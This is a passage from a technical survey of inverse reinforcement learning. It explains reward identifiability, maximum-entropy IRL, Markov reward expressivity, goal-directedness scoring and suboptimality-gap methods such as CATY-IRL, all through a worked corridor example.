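| State and action | Probability | ν = (0, 0, 0) | ν = (0, 0, 10) | ν = (0, 0, −10) | ν = (23.0, 25.5, 27.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go | 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0 |
| Start, stay | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 | −2.303 | 0 |
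| Road, go | 0.9 | −0.105 | −9.105 | 8.895 | 0.244 |
| Road, stay | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 | −2.303 | 0.244 |
| Goal, remain | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2.791 |

When ν = 0, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. It penalises rare actions heavily and common ones lightly, and Goal has no special status.

With ν = (0, 0, 10), the reward for entering Goal is −9.105, and each step there then gives a reward of 1. These later rewards are worth 10 on arrival and 9 one step earlier, so going from Road to Goal is worth −0.105. Staying is worth −2.303, since the soft value of Road is 0. The exponentials of these values are 0.9 and 0.1, as required.

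With ν = (0, 0, −10) the signs reverse. Each step at Goal now has a negative reward, but there is a bonus of 8.895 for entering it. An observer who read these rewards as preferences would conclude that the demonstrator likes being at Goal in one case and dislikes it in the other. Both rewards produce identical behaviour, so the fact that a reward reproduces behaviour exactly is no reason to read its value for a single state or action as a preference.

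Some comparisons are the same under all four rewards. For example, choosing "stay" once and then always going lowers the return by 2.28 at Start and 2.29 at Road. The demonstrator's mistakes therefore determine the ratio that perfect behaviour left undetermined, provided that the model of the mistakes is right.

Only the last column's reward depends on the state alone. Cao and colleagues show that, when transitions are deterministic, such a reward is unique up to an added constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Start can lead to Start or Road, and Road can lead to Road or Goal, so all the states in the corridor are linked. However, many noisy policies cannot be induced by any state-only reward, because the conditions it must meet usually outnumber the states.

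A numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows the same ambiguity in a larger problem, with ten states, five actions and a randomly generated reward. Cao and colleagues gave the learner the exact policy and transition probabilities, and fitted a reward from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. More data on this policy could not have helped, because the learner already knew it exactly. The match to the true reward improved when the learner was also given the same agent's policy under a different discount factor.

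### Maximum-entropy IRL

In practice the observer must estimate the reward from recordings. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, estimates it as the reward that makes the recordings most probable. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s, a), and the algorithm adjusts the weights θ.

The simplest case is a task with a fixed number of steps, deterministic transitions and no discounting. From a given starting state, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 produces the trajectory τ with probability

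P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ) over all possible trajectories. To see why, multiply the policy's probabilities along the trajectory. The soft values cancel in pairs, as the shaping terms did, and only the return and the value of the starting state remain.

The logarithm of this probability is θ·φ(τ) − log Z(θ). As a feature's weight increases, θ·φ(τ) grows at a rate equal to that feature's total in the recording. log Z(θ) grows at a rate equal to the feature's expected total under the model, because differentiating it averages the feature over trajectories, weighted by their probability. At the maximum, the two rates are equal on average over the recordings, so the fitted policy has the same expected features as the demonstrations.

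Abbeel and Ng used this condition for imitation. Many policies can satisfy it, and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the maximum-entropy approach as a principled way to find unique reward parameters. The parameters are unique only if no change in the weights amounts to shaping or to an added constant. The likelihood may also have no maximum. If every recording goes straight to Goal, increasing the reward for Goal always makes the recordings more probable, and the weights grow without limit.

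Matching features is also a weaker condition than matching the policy. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is being at Goal. The demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten has an expected discounted time there of 7.92. A soft-optimal agent with a reward of about (0, 0, 2.69) has the same expected discounted time at Goal, but it goes 89% of the time at Start and 91% at Road. No reward on this single feature induces the demonstrator's policy, although the fitted reward meets the feature condition.

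#### Random transitions

When the environment is random, multiplying the formula for P(τ) by the transition probabilities does not generally give a soft-optimal agent's trajectory distribution. Kim and colleagues show this with an example in which every action leads to a uniformly random state and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent's choices make no difference, so a soft-optimal agent chooses uniformly at random. The modified formula nevertheless makes trajectories through the high-reward state far more probable, as if the agent could control which state comes next.

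*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) identifies the missing term as the difference, at each step, between the value of the state the agent reached and the value it could expect before the transition. This difference is zero when transitions are deterministic. It is also zero when all states have the same value, which is why Cao and colleagues read the formula as a tacit assumption that the demonstrator is myopic. But in a deterministic environment, the formula also fits a demonstrator who plans ahead.

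Random transitions leave two ways of fitting the reward. One is to maximise the probability of the demonstrator's actions under the soft-optimal policy. The other is to minimise

L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·φ̂,

where J*(θ) is the best attainable return including the entropy bonus, and φ̂ is the average feature total in the recordings. The slope of J* is the expected feature total of the soft-optimal policy, so minimising L again equates the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two methods agree with unlimited data, and that on finite samples they agree if transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, luck in the sample separates them. L remains convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but the likelihood is generally not convex.

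Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of candidate policies, minimising L is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. The resulting reward can reproduce the behaviour very well, but it is only the logarithm of the copied policy. A very flexible reward model can fit well just by encoding a copied policy in this way.

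### When a deadline identifies the reward

Kim and colleagues study tasks that, unlike the corridor task so far, end after a known number of steps, with a reward function that stays the same throughout. They call a reward weakly identifiable if the behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory from the same start, up to a common constant. A reward is strongly identifiable if the behaviour determines the reward of every state-action pair up to a constant, which rules out shaping.

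Weak identification always holds for soft-optimal agents when the starting state and the transitions are deterministic, because the observer can use the formula for P(τ) to calculate differences in total reward from the probabilities. For strong identification, Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every point can be reached from every other, the reward is strongly identifiable for long enough tasks exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above one divides the length of every cycle.

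A periodic environment might force the agent to alternate between red and blue rooms. Raising the reward in every red room and lowering it in every blue one then changes the total reward of all trajectories from the same start by the same amount, so the behaviour stays the same. This no longer holds if the agent can stay put in even one state, because trajectories can then differ in how long they spend in red and blue rooms. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's rewards from its path through a maze should let the mouse stand still.

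The corridor does not meet the condition that every point can be reached from every other, because Goal has no way out. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for such cases, which the corridor satisfies. Three decisions from Start are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, as can be checked by hand. If two rewards induce the same behaviour and u is the difference between them, every run must have the same total of u. "Stay, stay, stay" and "stay, stay, go" differ only in the last action, so u is the same for both actions at Start. Comparing these runs with "stay, go, stay" and "stay, go, go" shows that u has the same value at Road, and "go, go, remain" extends this to Goal. The rewards therefore differ by a constant. Cao and colleagues generalise the result to random transitions, provided that the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

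The extra information comes from how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. An agent with one step left ignores the value of the next state, so its choice reveals the immediate reward separately from future ones. The observer therefore needs a demonstrator who knows when the task will end and plans for it, which a mouse in a maze may not do.

### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can change from step to step, the ambiguity comes back. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the finite-task version of the formula,

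r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)],

with ν equal to zero at the end. There is now one free number for each state at each step. In their experiments, which use a grid of 25 squares and 50 steps, this makes 1,250 free numbers. They choose among the rewards with one of two assumptions about what a plausible reward looks like.

The first assumption is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the end of the task and extends a constant reward backwards until it can no longer explain the policy, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. In tests with five true changes, the algorithm recovered all the times of change when given either the exact policy or eight million recorded trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with one million trajectories and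 1.1 with 200,000. These figures measure the timing of the changes, not whether the reward in each interval was right.

The second assumption is that the reward at every step combines the same few features, with weights that change over time. If the rewards for successive steps form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is its rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. In a grid with a home square and a water square, the method recovered features for both. Different sets of features can produce the same rewards, so Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which an observer who doesn't know the true features could not do.

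## Whether every behaviour has a consistent reward

The zero reward is consistent with every policy, so in a trivial sense every behaviour has a consistent reward. A strictly consistent reward sounds harder to find, because it has to make all other behaviour worse. For a deterministic demonstrator, it takes one line to write down:

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

This indicator reward is 1 for each action that matches the demonstrator's and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator therefore receives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. No policy can earn more, and a single departure from the demonstrator's behaviour at time t reduces the total by γᵗ. Any action the demonstrator would not take has an advantage of exactly −1, whatever the environment's transitions. In the corridor, this reward equals the earlier one that penalises standing still, plus 1 at every step.

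Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider defining a task as a policy that the reward should make optimal. They call finding such a reward "rather trivial", at least for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

Suppose someone flips a coin in each of 20 states to choose between two actions, and then sticks to the results. Each of the 1,048,576 possible policies has a strictly consistent reward. An observer who looks for one will find it whether or not the demonstrator wants anything, so finding it is no evidence of a goal. For a noisy demonstrator, the log-policy reward is likewise consistent with any such behaviour under the soft-optimal model.

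### The same result in control theory

Kalman's condition on the return difference rules out some stable control laws. For example, suppose a machine's state x follows ẋ = −x + u, where u is the steering signal, so x returns to zero when u = 0. The law u = 0.5x uses effort to slow this return. Under an index that penalises x² and u² separately, setting u = 0 makes both penalties smaller, so no such index makes the law optimal.

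*Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) allowed the index to include a cross term, the product of state and control. The paper showed that every linear system with nondynamic feedback, where the control depends only on the current state, is then optimal for some quadratic index. For the law above, one such index penalises (u − 0.5x)², which expands to u² − xu + 0.25x². This penalty is zero when the machine follows the law and positive otherwise, so, like the indicator reward, it favours whatever the demonstrator does. The paper also extended the result to sufficiently smooth controllers with internal dynamics by adding derivatives of the control to the index.

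### Demonstrators who randomise

The indicator reward works only if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. A demonstrator that randomises must be indifferent between the actions it mixes, as the advantage test showed, so no ordinary reward can make its policy the only optimal one. The geometric reason is that every occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, as a proposition in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states.

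The demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten in the corridor has the same occupancy measure as an agent that picks one of three plans at the beginning and follows it. The agent picks "always go" with probability 97.8%, "stay at Start forever" with probability 1.1%, and "walk to Road and stop there" with probability 1.1%. Under any reward, the demonstrator's return is the average of the three plans' returns, weighted by these probabilities, so it can equal the highest of them but never exceed it.

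Some agents nevertheless have a good reason to randomise. Suppose an agent in the corridor wants to divide its discounted time equally among the three states. It can do this by staying with probability 7/9 at Start and 8/9 at Road, which gives each state a discounted time of 10/3. Every deterministic policy spends more than 80% of its discounted time in one state. The agent is maximising the entropy of its time across states, which is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and this randomising policy is the only optimal one. As with the demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten, only constant state rewards are consistent with this policy.

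Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some objectives of this type, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. They argue that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while an entropy objective may have none. They solve such problems with a reward that changes during training. In one version, applied to entropy, the reward is highest for whatever the agent has visited least so far, and the average of the successive policies approaches the optimum.

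Zahavy and colleagues also count apprenticeship learning among these problems, because the learner minimises a distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's. An agent that successfully imitates a randomising expert in this way has a clear objective, but no reward is strictly consistent with its behaviour.

### A preference that no Markov reward captures

A demonstrator may also accept several policies and reject the rest. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of sets of acceptable deterministic policies that no Markov reward captures. A Markov reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The paper also gives examples of partial rankings of policies, and of trajectories, that no such reward captures.

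Their main example has two states, with actions A and B available in both. A policy is acceptable if it takes A in one state and B in the other. This is like a diner who doesn't mind which hand holds the fork, as long as the other holds the knife.

Take the simplest case, where the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. Write J(AB) for the return from choosing A in the first state and B in the second. Each state's reward depends only on the action taken there, so

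J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB).

If AB and BA both earn the maximum return, AA and BB must earn it as well. A reward that gives the maximum to both acceptable arrangements therefore also gives it to two forks. Letting the acceptable policies earn different returns does not help, because the equation also prevents AB and BA from both earning more than AA and BB. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help either. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

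Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists for a given task. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows.

1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Use a linear program to look for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.
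4. If the best ε is positive, return the reward. Otherwise, report that none exists.

Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If the linear program succeeds, the optimal policy is acceptable, so any such path from an unacceptable policy passes through the fringe. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, and the fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one. In the diner's case, the fringe is {AA, BB}, and the equation above rules out a positive ε.

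The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the reward can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the problem with a finite list of allowed values is NP-hard. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

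Several reward signals together can express more than one signal can. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a multidimensional reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For the diner, one signal could count discounted uses of A and another those of B. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies score at least 4.7 on each signal, while AA and BB each score zero on one. Requiring at least 4.7 on both signals therefore picks out exactly the acceptable policies.

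### Behaviour that depends on the past

A diner who picks up either utensil with the left hand and then the other with the right is following a rule that depends on history. So is a corridor demonstrator who waits at Start for exactly two steps before leaving. This demonstrator is perfectly predictable, but it both stays and leaves in the same state. A reward can make its behaviour optimal only if staying and leaving are equally good at Start, and then leaving at once is optimal too.

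Skalse and Abate describe reasonable goals that lead to such behaviour. An agent with two kinds of reward may want to maximise whichever total is smaller, so its next choice depends on how much of each it already has. A cautious agent may accept or refuse a gamble depending on what it has earned so far. They prove that when γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards can rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order only if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So a Markov reward's return cannot, for example, equal the logarithm of another's, and taking the logarithm is a standard way to model risk aversion.

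Putting the relevant history into the state ensures that a consistent reward exists. If the state of the corridor includes the number of steps already taken, the demonstrator who waits twice takes a single action in each state, and the indicator reward is strictly consistent with its behaviour. Abel and colleagues are wary of making rewards depend on history in general. They ask whether the state space would then have to change too, and note that such rewards become harder to learn as histories get longer. Also, with the full history in the state, every deterministic rule for choosing actions passes the test again, so passing it doesn't help an observer tell whether the demonstrator has a goal.

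### Restricting the rewards so that the test can fail

The test becomes informative when the observer limits the candidate rewards before looking at the behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues use a very small class of rewards in one proof, where the expert makes one choice between actions a₁ and a₂, starting from any of S states. The only feature is whether the action is a₁, so a linear reward is θ for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in every state. An expert who always chooses a₁ is consistent with any θ ≥ 0. If the expert chooses a₂ in even one state and a₁ in the rest, θ must be both ≤ 0 and ≥ 0, so only the zero reward is consistent.

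With 20 states, only two of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies are consistent with a nonzero reward in this class: always choosing a₁ and always choosing a₂. A person who chose the action in each state by flipping a coin would produce one of these two policies about twice in a million attempts. Consistency with such a reward is therefore good evidence that something other than chance explains the choices.

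A drawback of the restriction is that one slip in 20 states eliminates every informative reward, even if the expert prefers a₁. Lazzati and colleagues use this sensitivity to show that a method guaranteed to learn the feasible set may need data on the expert's choice in every state, because the expert could choose differently in any unobserved state.

Some restrictions on the reward do not let the test rule out any behaviour. In the corridor, rewards that depend only on the state can still make any of the four deterministic policies the only optimal one. For example, (0, 1, 0) favours walking to Road and stopping there. If the reward may depend only on being at Goal, it has the form (0, 0, θ), and stopping at Road is never the only optimal behaviour. It is worse than going on if θ is positive, and no better than staying at Start if θ is zero or negative. If the observer also assumes that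 being at Goal is not bad, only the zero reward is consistent with stopping at Road.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a utility function U, which plays the part of the reward, with predictions that treat every action as equally likely. In an MDP with a fixed number of steps and k actions in each state, it is

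MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σₜ (log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/k))],

where π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U and β sets how sharply it favours better actions. The expectation is over the behaviour of the policy π that the observer wants to score.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. Under this prediction, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A constant utility predicts a coin flip for any β, so it scores zero here even though it is consistent with everything the mouse could do.

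Doubling the utility does not change the score, because halving β gives the same prediction. However, the score does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative sign.

One experiment tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. The score fell towards zero as the policy became more random. A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies did well by accident. The score stayed high when the experiment searched over utility functions on states instead. The optimal policy headed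 for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. The utility with the highest score may therefore be narrower than the real goal.

### Whether "everything maximises something" is an objection

The indicator reward supports a familiar objection to inferring goals from behaviour. If every deterministic policy maximises some reward, then saying that an agent maximises a reward does not rule out any of those policies. The claim is true of a mouse looking for cheese, but also of a rock, which maximises a reward for lying still. The objection can also apply to MEG. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They conclude that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs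 would not be very insightful.

They reply that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude utility functions that overfit the behaviour. An observer can do this by leaving the agent's actions out of the utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues do, or by penalising complicated utility functions. They cite Orseau and colleagues (2018), who took the second approach by using a prior that favours simple utility functions when estimating the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device".

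A longer corridor shows why simplicity helps. Suppose there are 20 states with a choice between staying and going, followed by Goal. An indicator reward only restates the policy, and describing either one takes 20 bits, one for each state. Naming a single state to reward takes fewer than five bits, and if that state is Goal, the reward predicts all 20 choices of a demonstrator who always goes. A policy set by coin flips would match all 20 predictions with a probability of less than one in a million. The reward at Goal therefore compresses the policy, and the observer could have proposed that reward before seeing any behaviour.

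This reply seems right, but it limits what the observer can claim. The objection shows that the observer can't infer that an agent has a goal just because some reward fits its behaviour. The observer might still infer a goal when a simple reward, chosen from a small class, predicts many separate choices. But the observer has to decide which features count as simple, and can't do so from the behaviour alone. Even when a simple reward fits well, other pairs of a reward and a planning method may predict the same choices.

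A poor score is also weak evidence that the agent has no goal. Çelikok and colleagues' tired captain has definite preferences among the ports, although the standard test rejects them. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score may be misleadingly low if the observer has not measured what the agent is pursuing. For example, a mouse that always heads for water would score zero for pursuing cheese if the positions of the water and the cheese were unrelated.

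## Measuring how nearly a reward fits a set of trajectories

As the one-choice example showed, only the zero reward is consistent with an expert who chooses action a₁ in 19 of 20 states and a₂ in the other. Suppose the state is picked at random. If a₁ is worth 1 and a₂ is worth 0, the expert earns 0.95 on average, just short of the maximum of 1. If a₁ is instead worth −1 and a₂ is still worth 0, the expert averages −0.95, and the maximum is 0. The consistency test rejects both rewards, although the first is nearly right for this expert and the second is almost completely wrong.

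### The suboptimality gap

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. For a candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn, and let J^E(r) be the demonstrator's expected return. The suboptimality gap is

J*(r) − J^E(r).

Lazzati and colleagues call this the "(non)compatibility" of r, because a larger number means a worse fit. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when r is in the feasible reward set. The gap also equals the smallest attainable duality gap in the linear program for exact optimality. For the expert above, the two gaps are 0.05 and 0.95.

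Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a gap of 0.01. If the muffin is worth 0 instead, the gap is 1. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup in the first reward leaves the gap at 0.01, although an agent maximising the reward would then eat the soup instead of the cake. They defend this by arguing that somebody who eats a muffin gives no evidence about the other two dishes.

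The table shows the gap for the always-going demonstrator in the corridor, with γ = 0.9 as before. The last column is the demonstrator's return divided by the best return.

| Reward (Start, Road, Goal) | Demonstrator's return | Best return | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.95, 0, 1) | 9.05 | 9.5 | 0.45 | 0.953 |
| (5, 0, 1) | 13.1 | 50 | 36.9 | 0.262 |
| (0.0095, 0, 0.01) | 0.0905 | 0.095 | 0.0045 | 0.953 |
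| (10.95, 10, 11) | 109.05 | 109.5 | 0.45 | 0.996 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Staying at Start forever is the best plan under both rewards, (0.95, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 1). The exact test rejects both, but the demonstrator comes close to the best return only under the first.

The gap is the sum of the demonstrator's losses under the candidate reward, weighted by the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The loss from an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the return lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Under (0.95, 0, 1), the demonstrator's only mistake is leaving Start, which loses 0.45 and has weight 1, so the gap is 0.45. Under (0, 1, 0.95), the only mistake is leaving Road. This also loses 0.45, but it happens one step later, so its weight is 0.9 and the gap is 0.405. A mistake in a state the demonstrator never reaches has weight zero.

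A small gap shows only how well the demonstrator does under the reward, not how other policies do. For example, an agent that maximises (0.95, 0, 1) never leaves Start, so it earns nothing under the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues point out that even a gap of zero doesn't prevent this, because another policy may tie with the demonstrator's under the learned reward and do badly under the true one. Even a strictly consistent reward gives no guarantee if training produces only a nearly optimal policy. As a sufficient condition for safe use, Lazzati and colleagues require every policy that is nearly optimal under the learned reward to have an occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy's true return can differ from the demonstrator's by at most the total difference between their occupancies.

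### The gap depends on the scale of the reward

Dividing the reward (0.95, 0, 1) by 100 leaves every preference unchanged but also divides the gap by 100. An algorithm that searches for a small gap can therefore succeed by shrinking the reward, and the zero reward has a gap of zero. Saying that "the gap is below 0.01" means little without a fixed scale. Lazzati and colleagues require rewards to lie between −1 and 1, which limits how large the gap can get but does not prevent shrinking.

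The ratio in the table solves this problem because it doesn't change when the reward is 100 times smaller. However, it needs non-negative rewards and a positive best return, and adding a constant to the reward changes it. Adding 10 to every state's reward raises the ratio from 0.953 to 0.996, although the agent's incentives are the same. Lazzati and colleagues consider the ratio as an alternative but prefer the difference, because most work on reinforcement learning uses the difference and it is easier to analyse.

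Another option is to rescale every candidate so that its largest entry has absolute value 1. This works reasonably well for state rewards in the corridor, where (5, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0.2), with a gap of 7.38. It is less reliable when rewards can depend on actions, because potential shaping can make the entries very large without changing the gap. For example, applying the potential (0, 0, −100) to (0.95, 0, 1) gives a reward of −90 for entering Goal and 11 for each step there. The gap is still 0.45, but rescaling reduces it to 0.005. Comparing gaps is therefore most informative within a class of rewards that allows neither rescaling nor shaping.

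### Demonstrators who are known to make mistakes

If the observer knows that the demonstrator is imperfect, a gap of zero is the wrong target. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's loss under the true reward lies between two known numbers, L and U. They score a reward by the distance from its gap to this interval. The score is L minus the gap if the gap is below L, the gap minus U if it is above U, and zero if it lies in between.

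For the demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten, exact optimality excluded every reward that favours Goal. Under the true reward, this demonstrator earns 7.92 out of a possible 8.1, a loss of 0.18. If the observer knows that the loss is between 0.1 and 0.3, the true reward scores zero. The zero reward scores 0.1 because the demonstrator loses nothing under it. The reward (0, 0, 2) doubles the loss to 0.35 and scores 0.05.

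A positive L excludes the zero reward and limits the reward's scale. But the observer must first obtain L, a loss measured in units of the reward being sought. Poiani and colleagues assume only an upper limit, which is the case L = 0, so the zero reward is no longer excluded.

Lazzati and colleagues also extend the gap to soft-optimal demonstrators by adding the entropy bonus to both returns. This gap equals the function L(θ) that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimise, apart from the demonstrator's own entropy, which doesn't depend on the reward. Maximum-entropy IRL in that form therefore already minimises this gap. For the demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten, with λ = 1, the four rewards that induce the policy exactly have a gap of zero. The zero reward has a gap of about 2.3, so it no longer counts as a perfect fit.

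### What recordings leave open

The observer can estimate J^E(r) by adding up the candidate reward along each recording and averaging the totals. This doesn't require knowing what the demonstrator would do in any particular state. J*(r) is harder to estimate, because the best policy may visit states that the demonstrator never does.

Those are also the places where an optimal demonstrator's recordings barely constrain the reward. Skalse and colleagues obtain this result by keeping their condition on the function Ψ but allowing any set of optimal actions outside the visited states. They note that the reward for leaving the visited states may have to compensate for the value of what follows.

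For example, suppose a demonstrator stays at Start forever and staying earns 0. Goal could still earn 1 per step, which gives arriving at Road a value of 9, if the penalty for choosing "go" at Start is more than 8.1. No recording of this demonstrator can show whether Goal is worthless or whether it is valuable but the penalty for reaching it is too large.

Skalse and colleagues' theorems assume infinitely many recordings. A finite set adds uncertainty, because the demonstrator may visit a state missing from it rarely rather than never.

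### Learning the whole feasible set

An observer could learn the entire feasible set and then check whether a candidate reward is in it. This is practical if there are few enough states to list in a table, but not if a state is, say, the position and speed of every car on a road. Reinforcement learning theorists often assume that large environments are linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has d known features and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. An agent that knows its reward can then learn to act well from an amount of data that depends on d and not on the number of states.

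Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't help with learning the feasible set. They make the task as easy as possible by letting the learner choose any state and see which action the expert would take there. Their proof uses the one-choice problem with S states, where a reward is a single number θ, the value of a₁. Here θ lies between −1 and 1.

Consider S + 1 possible experts: one who always chooses a₁ and, for each state, one who chooses a₂ only in that state. The feasible set is [0, 1] for the first expert and {0} for each of the others. Whatever measure of distance the learner uses, these two sets are a fixed distance c apart, and no answer is closer than c/2 to both.

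Suppose the learner asks about fewer than S states and the expert chooses a₁ in all of them. The learner hasn't asked about at least one state j, so it can't tell whether the expert chooses a₁ everywhere or chooses a₂ at j. It therefore gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong by at least c/2 in one of them. A learner that guarantees a smaller error needs at least S queries.

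The printed proof allows any failure probability δ below 1/2, which is enough to force all S queries if the learner chooses them by a fixed rule, but not if it chooses them at random. For example, a learner that queries 19 of 20 states at random misses the exceptional state only 5% of the time. Requiring δ to be below 1/(2S) forces all S queries even for random learners, and for any fixed δ below 1/2 the number of queries needed still grows in proportion to S.

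The difficulty comes from the expert's policy, because a linear MDP puts no structure on it. Lazzati and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm exists if the learner knows the policy in every state. They also prove that the same number of queries is necessary when the expert's loss lies in a known interval.

The suboptimality gap avoids this problem because it changes gradually. With 1,000 states, one exceptional choice shrinks the feasible set from [0, 1] to {0}, but it raises the gap for θ = 1 only from 0 to 0.001. A learner that has to estimate the gap only to within 0.01 can ignore that choice. The gap is also more practical because an algorithm can calculate it for one reward at a time, but can't output every member of the feasible set, which is infinite.

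### CATY-IRL

Lazzati and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called CATY-IRL, which decides whether a candidate reward's gap is below a threshold. The learner starts with recordings of the demonstrator and can explore the environment, whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. Every episode has H steps, with no discounting.

1. Explore the environment without a reward, until the data are good enough to estimate J* to within ε/2 for any reward that might come later. This is called reward-free exploration.
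2. Take a candidate reward, add it up along each recording, and average the totals to estimate J^E.
3. Use the exploration data to compute the best return under the candidate reward, which gives an estimate of J*.
4. Subtract the estimate of J^E from the estimate of J*. If the demonstrator's loss lies between L and U, calculate the distance from the result to that interval.
5. Accept the reward if the result is at most a threshold η.

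With enough data, both estimates are within ε/2 of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, so the estimated gap is within ε of the true gap. This holds for all the candidate rewards at once, so the observer can think of new candidates after exploring and test them without collecting more data. Planning is the least reliable step for a neural-network reward in a large environment, where researchers usually have to train a policy and see how it behaves.

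#### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the observer wants to accept rewards with a gap of at most Δ = 0.5 and can estimate gaps to within ε = 0.1. The reward (0.95, 0, 1) should pass, because its true gap is 0.45, but the estimate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55. With η = 0.5, the algorithm may therefore reject it.

Setting η = Δ + ε = 0.6 avoids such false negatives. Every reward with a gap of at most 0.5 passes, but some with gaps between 0.5 and 0.7 may pass too. Setting η = Δ − ε = 0.4 avoids false positives. No reward with a gap above 0.5 passes, and every reward with a gap of at most 0.3 does, but (0.95, 0, 1) may fail. η determines which kind of error the observer risks, and ε determines how many rewards could be misclassified. Halving ε halves the width of the uncertain band but requires about four times as much data.

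An estimated gap can't establish exact consistency in this way. If Δ = 0, avoiding false positives requires η = −ε, and then no reward is sure to pass. A large estimated gap shows that a reward is inconsistent, but a small one could come from a true gap of zero or a slightly positive one.

### How much data is enough

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of recordings that step 2 needs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

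(2H²/ε²) · ln(4n/δ)

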